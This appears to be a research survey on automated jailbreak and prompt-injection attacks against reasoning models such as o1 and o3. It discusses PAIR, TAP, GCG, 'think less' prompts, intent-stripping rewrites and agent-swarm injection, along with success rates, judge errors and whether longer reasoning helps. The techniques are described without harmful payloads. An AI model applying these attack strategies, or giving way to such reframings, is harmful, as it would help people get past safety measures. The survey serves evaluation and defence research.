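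Withholding the reasoning trace from the attacker model is a sensible way to keep the attack working, but it means the experiment doesn't test attackers that use the trace or measure harmful material that appears only there. Although the targets were open models, the attacker model received no more than it would have from a provider that hides the trace.

Before training with EOPSA, the target model, Qwen3-4B, resisted PAIR on 72 of the 100 requests and TAP on 74. Afterward, it resisted both attacks on all 100. Models trained with three rival methods resisted PAIR on 95 to 98 requests and TAP on 90 to 100. The paper's description of the attacks gives neither the query budget nor the name of the attacker model, so it's hard to say how severe the test was.

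Liu and colleagues used GCG to try to make the target begin a harmful answer before it had reasoned. The model trained with STAR-1, one of the rival methods, had resisted TAP on every request. It resisted this attack on only 55 of 100, fewer than the untrained model's 79. This may be because much of STAR-1's protection comes from the reasoning that GCG skipped.

Even with the reasoning trace removed, a reasoning model's refusals may help the attacker. After working through a safety rule, the model can explain in its answer which part of the request it objects to and what it would do instead, and the attacker model can use that explanation to write its next prompt. A provider that wants its model to explain refusals politely may therefore make it easier to jailbreak, though how much easier has to be measured.

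### Many small chances add up

An attack can succeed on a large share of requests even when each prompt rarely works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 2% chance per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts succeeds about 40% of the time. At the same 2% chance, the TAP tree with 24 queries would succeed on 38% of requests and the PAIR run with 96 queries on 86%, although the target is equally robust in both cases.

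For the same reason, the success rate per attempt can be much lower than the success rate per request in the same experiment. The PAIR run, for example, could have succeeded on 2% of attempts and 86% of requests.

Real attacks don't fit the formula exactly, because attempts within a chain depend on each other and requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half can't be jailbroken at all. The average is still 2%, but 25 attempts now succeed on 32% of requests rather than 40%, and more attempts can never raise the figure above 50%. Extrapolating from a few attempts to many is therefore risky. A graph of success against the number of queries is much more informative than a single percentage.

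Repeating a harmful request can work without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, without changing the wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, an ordinary setting for the randomness of the model's output. None of the requests succeeded when sent only once. After 100 tries each, a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions counted half of the requests as successful at least once, while an informal check by hand found about 42%.

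An attack with 96 queries should therefore have a control that sends the original request 96 times. Otherwise researchers may credit refinement with successes that came from repeated asking. This matters less for the original PAIR and TAP results, because those researchers set the target's temperature to 0 where they could. The target then gives nearly the same reply each time it gets the same prompt, so almost all the variation comes from the attacker model.

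Nguyen and colleagues also showed that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with five separate searches, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fiction, succeeded on 32% with a single reply. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave DeepInception five replies, the rates became 16% and 66%. Cutting the searches reduced the number of starting points as well as queries, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. The result does fit Chao and colleagues' finding that varied starting points help more than long refinement.

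### What a small test can't rule out

Many of these experiments use only 50 or 100 requests, because each one can take dozens of queries. With so few requests, a model can resist every attack in the test without being robust. If an attack fails on all 50, the true success rate on similar requests could still be about 7%. At a true rate of 7.1%, the chance of seeing no success in 50 requests is 0.929^50, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95% interval. With 100 requests and no success, the upper end is 3.6%.

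The same caution applies to comparisons. On Llama 2, TAP succeeded twice (4%) and PAIR never did (0%), which is too small a difference to show that TAP is better there. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded 30 times and PAIR 12, with 95% intervals of roughly 46–72% and 14–37%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In the EOPSA experiment, the improvement over the untrained model is far too large to be luck, but the difference between resisting 98 and 100 requests is weak evidence about which training method is best.

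These intervals account only for chance in which requests are in the test. The attacker model also samples its prompts at random, so a second run on the same requests can give a different result. Mehrotra and colleagues give this as one reason their success rates for PAIR differed from the published ones, along with changes that companies had made to the models in the meantime. Repeating the whole attack several times would show how much the results vary between runs, but researchers often skip this when the target model is expensive.

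### The original request or the rewritten one?

The prompt that succeeds may look very different from the original request. A judge can compare the reply with that prompt or with the original request, and the verdicts can differ.

In the arithmetic example, suppose the attacker model drifts to asking for 20 + 22 and the target answers 42. If the judge sees only the rewritten prompt and the reply, it will find a complete answer. It needs the original goal to detect that the target never said 19 + 22 was 42. Similarly, a request for dangerous instructions can gradually turn into a request for general background, which the target answers in full without giving any of the dangerous instructions.

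A judge can also count a successful attack as a failure. For example, the rewritten prompt might tell the target to write A for 41 and B for 42, and the target might answer B. A judge given only the original question and the reply can't connect B to 42, so it will probably record a failure. Attacks that use codes or substitute words create this problem.

Chao and colleagues gave their judge the rewritten prompt for context. Mehrotra and colleagues compared the reply with the original request, and their relevance check also removed many prompts that had drifted from that request. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, the judge also uses the original question, and must treat a reply with no relevant content as a refusal. A judge given the original request, the rewritten prompt and the reply could avoid both errors, but the longer input would give it more chances to misread something.

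### How the judge changes the result

Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with three human experts on 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 88% of the time. It wrongly counted 16% of the failures as jailbreaks and missed 7% of the real ones. Llama Guard agreed only 76% of the time and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, but it wrongly counted only 7% of the failures as jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard because they thought counting a failure as a jailbreak was the worse error and because anyone could rerun an open model.

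The choice of judge has a large effect on the measured success rate. If half of a set of replies are real jailbreaks, a judge with GPT-4's error rates would label 54.5% of the set as jailbreaks (93% of the real half plus 16% of the other half), while one with Llama Guard's would label 30%. Chao and colleagues' success rates for PAIR may therefore be too low. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 and measured 13% false positives and no misses, so their rates are probably too high.

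GCG's reported success rate on Llama 2 is a more extreme case. Mehrotra and colleagues list 54%, a figure from an early version of Chao and colleagues' paper. The updated version reports 2%, with a different judge and different requests.

Iterative refinement makes false positives more serious, because the judge can make a new mistake after every query. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies would count 39.5% of requests as jailbroken after 50 queries each, even if the target never produced anything harmful. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they seem to cluster. PAIR's failed attempts against Claude 2.1 produced about 9,000 replies, and Llama Guard accepted none of them. Its 7% error rate evidently doesn't apply to plain refusals, so most of its mistakes must come from more borderline replies.

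A false positive can also lower the final success rate, because PAIR stops as soon as its judge accepts a reply. If a stricter judge later rejects that reply, the attack counts as a failure on that request, although it might have succeeded if it had used the rest of its budget.

Using the same judge for every target doesn't make the comparison fair either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of two systems that differ only in how accurately the judge scores their outputs, yet their measured average success rates are 46% and 60%. This problem could easily affect reasoning models, as it did o1 in the Gray Swan arena, because a grader is less likely to misread a one-sentence refusal than a long answer.

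The threshold for success also varies between judges. TAP counts only the maximum score of 10 as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes, and one of the judges it tests, JADES, uses a threshold of 0.25 to convert its score to a yes or no. A reply that gives a few useful details and withholds the rest could therefore count as a success in that paper but not in TAP.

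Nguyen and colleagues measured how far such choices can change a ranking. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 requests each, and scored the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any reply that contains no listed refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The third uses the language model Qwen3-30B, following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table shows four of the attacks and the unmodified requests, averaged over the three models.

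| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under the first two scoring methods and last under the third. When the researchers read Vicuna's replies to the translated requests, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal, but the reply is useless to an attacker. PAIR ranks second under the first two methods and sixth under the third. Persuasive rewriting, which asks a language model to restate the request using persuasion techniques, ranks first under the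 third.

The trained classifier accepts far more of the translated replies than Qwen3-30B does, but none of DeepInception's fiction. Because it is more lenient in one case and stricter in the other, no single correction would make their results match.

The study doesn't establish which attack is best. PAIR had a budget of nine queries, a tenth of the original, and other attacks had different budgets. Nobody checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts in the main comparison against independent human labels, and the same model also helped run PAIR and the persuasive attack. The informal check of the repeated requests agreed well with its verdicts, which is some reason to trust it more than keyword matching. Researchers who save all the replies can later rescore them with a judge that took no part in the search, and check a sample by hand.

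## Does more thinking time protect o1 from an attacker that adapts?

In a January 2025 study, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, kept everything else about the models the same, and attacked them with a model that revised its prompts after each failure. Longer reasoning protected the models well when the attacker tried to corrupt their arithmetic, but it made little difference when the attacker tried to get answers to harmful questions.

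### How the attack works

The researchers call the attack a language model program, which is ordinary code that runs an attacker model in a loop. After each failure, the attacker model gets a description of how the target responded, reasons about what went wrong, and writes another prompt. The search ends at the first success or after 25 attempts. The design imitates human red-teamers, who rely heavily on trial and error.

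Zaremba and colleagues describe their attack as similar in structure to PAIR. Unlike PAIR's original attackers, theirs was a reasoning model, though a small one, and they left it free to choose any strategy. It had fewer queries than the 90 in the original PAIR experiments and used them in one long chain instead of 30 short ones. Chao and colleagues had found that trying many different openings worked better than long refinement, so this search may have been fairly weak. But a reasoning model may be less likely to repeat itself than the attackers of 2023.

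OpenAI had not trained the targets against these attacks, and nothing in the prompts warned them about the type of attack to expect.

### Tasks with clear and unclear rules

In the arithmetic tasks, the target must add or multiply two numbers, or solve a problem from MATH, a collection of harder mathematics questions. The prompt includes a marked block of text and an instruction to ignore it. The attacker can write almost anything inside the block, and tries to make the target answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

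The rule-following task uses an internal OpenAI test of whether a model obeys rules from the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. The researchers chose unambiguous rules. The attacker writes the whole prompt and tries to make the target break one of these rules.

The misuse task uses StrongREJECT's forbidden questions but not its jailbreaks. The attacker again writes the whole prompt and may ask anything that could draw out information relevant to the original question. The StrongREJECT grader then evaluates the target's reply against that question.

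Anyone can check whether an attack succeeded on arithmetic and rule-following tasks, but even human evaluators often disagree on misuse questions. For example, they may disagree about whether a reply about plagiarism contains only general information or enough detail to help someone cheat. Zaremba and colleagues separated the two kinds of task so that unclear rules would not obscure the effect of reasoning. They compare the rules to laws and the model to a judge, and study whether a judge with more time applies a clear law more reliably. They leave the drafting of good laws to other research.

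### Longer reasoning protects the arithmetic

On the arithmetic tasks, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the targets reasoned for longer. Zaremba and colleagues report that longer reasoning also helped with rule following.

The arithmetic result is easy to understand because the prompt contains everything the target needs to resist the attack. In one published reasoning trace, from a different attack on the same kind of task, the model identified repeated claims that the answer was 42, returned to the instruction to ignore the block containing them, and computed the correct product.

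The graphs for the attacker model may be misleading, because they show the target's compute over a whole search, which ends at the first success or the 25th attempt. If this is a total rather than an average per attempt, a search that succeeds immediately will show low compute because it ended early. Low compute would then correlate with successful attacks even if extra reasoning gave no protection.

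Other attacks in the study don't have this problem, and they gave similar results. With longer reasoning, the success rate of a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour, also fell towards zero on arithmetic. The success rate of attacks hidden in web pages that the target had to read fell towards zero in most settings. Longer reasoning even helped in nearly all tasks against a white-box attack that directly optimised the target's internal representation of the input, although a strong enough version still worked well.

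In some settings, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. An attacker who wanted the model to answer with seven times the correct result needed it to find the correct result first, which it could not do with very little reasoning. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found a similar effect when it tested attacks on Qwen-Flash with thinking mode on and off. In a banking scenario, turning thinking on raised one attack's success rate from 33% to 66%. According to the paper, reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated malicious instructions but no better at recognising them.

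### Longer reasoning does little for misuse prompts

Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that longer reasoning helped against the attacker model on the misuse questions. The attacker consistently succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute.

The same study got a very different result with fixed jailbreaks. The researchers combined 60 StrongREJECT questions with 35 known jailbreak techniques and scored the replies by goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective techniques for each question. The scores rose almost steadily as reasoning increased. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that thinking time protects a model against harmful requests in general.

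A later paper, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight model. Fixed templates succeeded on 12.2% of harmful requests, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 94%. The experiment did not vary the amount of reasoning, so it shows only that a model that resists most fixed attacks can still be vulnerable to an adaptive one.

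### Can ambiguous policies explain the difference?

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the misuse result to a mismatch between the StrongREJECT grader and OpenAI's policies, not to a failure of robustness. Many of the questions are dual-use requests, and the attacker usually tries early on to remove any sign of bad intent. In their example, the attacker turns a question about hiding plans for self-harm into a general question about online privacy. OpenAI's policies allow the target to answer the new question, but the grader can still count the answer as relevant to the original one. In OpenAI's summary of the study, they write that some of the information is "not prohibited in all circumstances", so the attacker can find a context in which the policy tells the target to provide it.

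This would explain why longer reasoning doesn't help. A target that reasons ten times as long about an innocent-looking question will still find nothing wrong with it. It would also explain why the attacker needs so few attempts, since removing the intent takes only one rewrite. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), PAIR and TAP also succeeded mostly in the first steps, which the study attributes to a small, well-chosen reframing. The fixed jailbreaks, by contrast, probably leave more of the harmful question for the target to recognise.

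The rule-following task also supports the explanation. The attacker controlled the whole prompt there too, yet longer reasoning helped, so that control alone can't account for the misuse result. The comparison with arithmetic is weaker evidence because the arithmetic prompts stated the rule, while the misuse task required the target to recall OpenAI's policies from its safety training. Longer reasoning might help a model apply a rule it can read but not recall one it learned imperfectly.

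However, the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result, and they don't report how many of the successful replies actually complied with policy. They give a few examples of the problem, including a reply to a question about how people plagiarised in the past, which the grader failed although the researchers saw nothing illegal in it.

"Mismatch" also covers two different situations. The reply might be too general to help anyone do harm, in which case the grader was too strict and the attack failed. Or it might contain what the attacker originally wanted, in which case the model followed its policy and the attacker still got the information. OpenAI would fix a fault in the model differently from a fault in the policy, but either would be equally useful to someone with harmful intentions.

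Results on open models raise a further problem. Wu and Xiang varied the reasoning of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. When the prompt contained a clear instruction to ignore commands hidden in other text, longer reasoning helped a lot. QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of such attacks at the lowest setting and 75% at the highest. On harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, the models hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% throughout. (These figures count only the final answer, not the visible reasoning.)

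Wu and Xiang also suggest ambiguity as a plausible reason for longer reasoning not helping. But they used fixed harmful requests, which no attacker rewrote to remove the intent. If longer reasoning fails to help even with these requests, the attacker's rewriting can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark's 45 categories range from personal insults to malware, and some of them may be ambiguous without any rewriting. The open models may also have known less about safety policies than o1, which would limit what they could gain from reasoning about those policies.

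*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes instead that extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. If so, a rewritten request might get past a long chain of reasoning because it is unfamiliar, even if the policy is clear. This hypothesis doesn't fully fit OpenAI's results, since OpenAI had given o1 safety training on harmful requests but no training against the arithmetic attacks. Training a model on rewritten requests could help tell the two explanations apart. This should make the model's extra reasoning more useful if unfamiliarity is the problem, but if ambiguity is the problem, it should help only to the extent that it also teaches the model which requests the policy allows.

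Experts on OpenAI's policies could test the ambiguity explanation more directly by reading the successful replies alongside the rewritten prompts, without knowing how long the target had reasoned. If most replies broke the policy, and did so as often after long reasoning as after short reasoning, the explanation would be wrong. Researchers could also repeat the attack using only requests that the policy forbids in every context. If ambiguity is the cause, longer reasoning should then reduce the attacker's success, much as it did for rule following. If success stayed high, the cause would have to be something else.

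### What human attackers achieved

Zaremba and colleagues also had forty red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, trying to get erotic or extremist content, help with illicit behaviour, or content about self-harm. The red-teamers did not know which level they were attacking, and the researchers randomised the order and rotated people between batches. Expert human judges decided whether each reply broke OpenAI's policies.

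The red-teamers continued until they had 20 effective prompts for each level, 100 in all. The researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels, so each level was tested against 80 prompts written for the others.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred prompts that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

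The red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the average falls slightly from level 2 to level 3 and hardly changes at level 4. Each average comes from only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2.5 attempts at level 1 and 5 at level 5. The small dip could easily be chance, and even the difference between levels 1 and 5 is only about twice its standard error.

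The transfer rate falls mainly over the first three levels. The last three percentages correspond to 17, 16 and 15 successes out of 80, so they give almost no evidence that reasoning beyond level 3 helped. The decline from 36% may also somewhat exaggerate the benefit of more reasoning, because the levels were tested on different prompts. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had succeeded against the four higher levels, and level 5 on prompts that had succeeded against the four lower ones, so level 1 had the harder test if prompts that beat a stronger setting are better attacks.

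These results partly support the ambiguity explanation. When human experts applied the actual policies, successful attacks took much more work than the attacker model's few attempts, and longer reasoning seemed to help. But the red-teamers still got 20 replies that broke the policy at the highest level, so the target's failures weren't all due to a grader that misapplied the rules.

The added protection is also modest against an attacker with time to spare. An average of 11.0 attempts per success means about 9% of attempts succeed, and an average of 22.6 means about 4% do. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 25 tries would succeed at least once 91% of the time at the lowest level of thinking time and 68% of the time at the highest.

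### Making the model think less

An attacker who can't change the effort setting may still be able to make the target reason less. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "think less" attack, based on a prompt that human red-teamers found, which leads the model to answer after unusually little reasoning. Adding it to a many-shot attack that works well when the target reasons only briefly made the many-shot attack more effective, especially against o1-mini. The "think less" attack shortened o1-preview's reasoning much less than o1-mini's, though the researchers note that a different prompt might work better.

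The researchers also checked whether their other attacks had worked by unintentionally making the model think less. In most cases, those attacks did not change the length of the reasoning much, and in some they made it longer. A provider can watch for "think-less" attacks, which deliberately shorten the reasoning, by flagging requests that use unusually little compute for their effort setting.

Very long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, which they call nerd sniping, and the attacker model occasionally found prompts that triggered them. The extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, since a confusing prompt could produce both. Still, a higher setting helps only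 on average, and an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

### Later tests of reasoning effort

Researchers have since varied the effort setting on newer OpenAI models. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) used an attacker model to write jailbreaks for HarmBench requests. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) tested its attack on 50 HarmBench requests. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

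| Target and attack | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, *Jailbreak-Zero* | 14.0% | 23.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* | 72% | 76% | – | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Yin and colleagues, one attempt | – | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Yin and colleagues, ten attempts | – | 48.4% | 45.0% | 43.6% |

None of these results shows a drop to near zero. The GPT-5-mini figures correspond to 36, 38 and 34 successes out of 50, which are too close together to show a trend. *Jailbreak-Zero* also reports a 0% success rate against GPT-5 at medium effort, but the interface rejected most of those prompts with an error before the model produced any output. *Jailbreak-Zero* suggests that a separate filter may have blocked them, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

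*Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested three attacks on gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. Two succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The third succeeded less often, and its success rate also changed little with effort.

The prompt-injection results are especially relevant because in prompt injection, as in OpenAI's arithmetic tasks, the target should ignore part of its input. Yin and colleagues found a small benefit from longer reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker with only 4 billion parameters against a series of increasingly robust OpenAI models. At test time it wrote ten prompts for each case without seeing the target's replies, so it had adapted during training but not during the attack. The researchers also used the same trained attacker at every effort level. An attacker trained specifically against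 high effort might have removed the small benefit.

During training, the attacker stopped openly contradicting the user's request and began to present its own task as part of it. OpenAI's attacker did something similar with the misuse questions. In both cases, little in the target's input looks wrong, even though a rule against following instructions in retrieved text is much clearer than a policy on dual-use information. Even with a clear rule, then, reasoning may not help if the attacker can hide that the rule applies.

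Evidence from human attackers is also mixed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition, run with the UK AI Security Institute, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their policies. Turning reasoning on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, but longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. The report calls this evidence inconclusive. VentureBeat relays results from a browser test of Anthropic's more recent Claude Opus 4.8 against an adaptive attacker. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time when the model was thinking and never when it wasn't. Both rates are so low that the difference hardly matters, but they don't show that thinking helped.

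*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports the most demanding recent test. For each of 100 scenarios, 16 attacker agents shared notes and a total of up to 320 queries. They tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which the researchers could check exactly, as with OpenAI's arithmetic. In the main comparison, every target had its thinking set to high and its reasoning trace hidden. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust target, resisted every attack within 150 queries when the attackers were weaker Gemini models. When the attackers ran Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after all 320.

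Kurakin and colleagues did not vary the amount of thinking in that test, so it can't show how much the high setting contributed. But it does show that a target can appear completely robust on a clear task until a stronger attacker is used. OpenAI's arithmetic results came from a small attacker model with 25 attempts, and a more capable one with hundreds of attempts might have found prompts that worked even after long reasoning.

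## How did o3 and other frontier models fare against PAIR and TAP, and does their greater ability explain it?

OpenAI's study of o1 varied the target's thinking time and used one small attacker model, while Panfilov and colleagues ran 22 attacker models against 29 targets, including o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. They found that attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker was at least as capable as the target. o3 followed this pattern, and the results give no sign that it was harder to jailbreak than expected from its general ability. Ability can't explain everything, though, because some early Llama models were far harder to jailbreak than much more capable models.

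### How the study varied the attacker

The study first appeared in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* and covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, covers more than 600.

The design depended on removing the attackers' refusals. More capable models often have more safety training, so comparing unmodified attackers could hide the advantage of greater ability, as may have happened with GPT-3.5 in the original PAIR experiments.

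Panfilov and colleagues used four attacks: PAIR, TAP, PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), which rewrites requests to make them more persuasive, and Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the harmful one over several turns. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. OpenAI's o1 study used the same number of attempts, while PAIR's original budget was 90.

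The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. An attacker's success also correlated with its score on the social science questions, perhaps because disguising a request partly requires persuasion. The researchers recommend that developers measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are before releasing them.

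### The capability-gap curve

The researchers summarise the relationship in one equation:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The success rate is per request. The gap is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's. The logit of a proportion p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 90% to 95% on the benchmark counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. That is reasonable because the first improvement halves the errors, while the second removes only a tenth.

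An attacker that scores 62% and a target that scores 85% have logits of 0.49 and 1.73, so the gap is about −1.25. The equation multiplies this gap by 1.73 and subtracts 0.79, which gives −2.94, or a success rate of 5%. If attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the success rate is 31%, whatever the score is. To succeed on half of the requests against the target that scores 85%, an attacker would need to score about 90%.

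The target therefore still has the advantage when the two models are equally capable. The attacker has the harder task because it must find a disguise that gets past the target and still elicits the intended information, while the target has to recognise the request and decline. But 31% is a high failure rate for a safety measure, especially when the attacker has only 25 attempts.

### What the fitted lines show for o3

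Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate line to the results for each target. The slope and constant are 1.01 and +0.73 for o3, 0.92 and +0.62 for o3-mini, and 1.12 and +0.92 for o4-mini. The table shows the fitted, not measured, success rates that these lines and the general curve give for attackers of different ability, assuming in each case that the target scores 85% on MMLU-Pro.

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | General curve | o3 line | o3-mini line | o4-mini line |
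|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2.14 | 1% | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| 62% | −1.25 | 5% | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| 75% | −0.64 | 13% | 52% | 51% | 55% |
| 85% | 0 | 31% | 67% | 65% | 72% |

For an attacker scoring 62%, the general curve predicts a jailbreak on one request in twenty, while o3's own line predicts more than one in three. The lines cross only when the attacker is far more capable than the target, so at every realistic gap o3 looks easier to jailbreak than the general curve implies. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 5% as the rate at which a mid-sized open model can jailbreak o3. The paper doesn't explain why the two predictions differ.

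o3's line is itself a rough guide. Its R² is 0.29, meaning that the capability gap accounts for only 29% of the variation in the results against o3. Some of the remaining scatter is chance: with 50 requests, an attack whose true success rate is 37% will usually come out somewhere between 24% and 50%. The rest presumably reflects differences between attackers that an MMLU-Pro score doesn't capture, such as how inventive they are. There is also only one line per target, so the lines can't show whether PAIR or TAP was the greater threat to o3.

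At the same capability gap, the three OpenAI models are almost equally vulnerable. If the lines are right, the three models' safety training is about equally effective, and a given attacker would do better against a smaller model than against o3 mainly because the smaller model is less capable.

### Does ability explain the resistance?

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to results from Qwen2.5 models, Alibaba's open chat models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, and found that it also predicted the results for the closed reasoning models well. If deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason over safety rules, gave a lot of protection beyond what the model's ability provides, attacks on the closed models should have succeeded less often than the curve predicts.

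This suggests that much of o3's resistance comes from being more capable than the models attacking it. A more capable target is better at recognizing what a disguised request is for, and a weaker attacker writes clumsier disguises. o3's own line also supports this. o3 may match the Qwen2.5 models or do worse than the general curve, but neither comparison shows it resisting attacks better than expected for its ability.

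*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* mentions an earlier sign of this pattern, a 2022 study in which Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models resisted human red-teamers better, although they tested only three sizes. The pattern also affects how far safety benchmarks can be trusted. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report on jailbreak tests of commercial models, cites reviews finding that many safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability than with safety.

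A weakness of this argument is that ability and reasoning are hard to separate. A reasoning model normally uses its chain of thought on MMLU-Pro, which raises its score. The same chain of thought might help it recognize a disguised request. If so, ability and reasoning could both explain the resistance, because the benchmark score already includes the benefit of reasoning. The Qwen2.5 comparison is evidence against a large extra benefit from training on safety rules in particular, but it is much weaker evidence about whether reasoning helps.

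More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers have had more time to improve their safety training. A curve fitted across many models therefore doesn't show how much of the decline in attack success comes from capability and how much from safety training. A model made more capable without further safety training might be less protected than the curve predicts.

The best evidence that safety training matters independently of ability comes from the early Llama models, which Panfilov and colleagues found to be far more robust than their capability scores predict. In the original experiments, TAP also succeeded far less often against the small Llama 2-7B than against GPT-4. Overrefusal, which the capability curve doesn't account for, may explain part of this robustness. Even so, the Llama results show that a target's robustness doesn't depend only on its ability.

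### PAIR and TAP against other frontier models

*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different team than EOPSA, tested PAIR, TAP and five other attacks on eight targets, including several models from the same period as o3. It used 400 HarmBench requests and allowed only 10 queries per request. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The table shows the share of requests on which four of the attacks succeeded.

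| Target | PAIR | TAP | CodeAttack | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.8% | 22.2% | 46.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 22.5% | 25.3% | 64.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 41.0% | 70.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.0% | 36.0% | 65.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 37.5% | 44.3% | 86.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 10.8% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 87.5% | 95.5% |

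DeepSeek-R1 is the only target here that always reasons before it answers, and it was the easiest of the seven to jailbreak with any of these attacks. PAIR and TAP both succeeded against it more often than against GPT-4o, a less capable model that doesn't reason. Ability and a long chain of thought therefore aren't enough to make a model robust. This doesn't mean that deliberative alignment fails, because R1 comes from another developer with its own approach to safety training.

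The two Llama models also go against the capability trend. The 70B version is much more capable than the 8B version, yet every attack in the table did at least as well against the 70B version.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest exception. Its general ability was broadly comparable to GPT-4.1's, but PAIR succeeded against it 4% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4.1. By a rough calculation using the general curve's slope of 1.73, a gap that large would require Claude to be about 1.4 logits more capable. If GPT-4.1 scored 80% on MMLU-Pro, Claude would have to score about 94%. Anthropic's safety measures must account for most of the difference.

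Even Claude's low rates depend on the small limit of 10 queries. Successful attacks on Claude took an average of 7.4 queries with both PAIR and TAP. The average would have been 5.5 if successes had been spread evenly over the ten queries. Many came late, so both methods would probably have found more with additional queries. Against DeepSeek-R1, PAIR's successes took only 4.2 queries on average.

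In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested TAP on 100 harmful requests, with 80 queries per request and reasoning switched off in the targets. They scored the responses with the HarmBench judge. TAP succeeded on 36% of requests against GPT-4o and 17% against Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han also ran a control that many studies lack, sending each request 80 times without rewriting it. This succeeded on 11% of requests against GPT-4o and 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.

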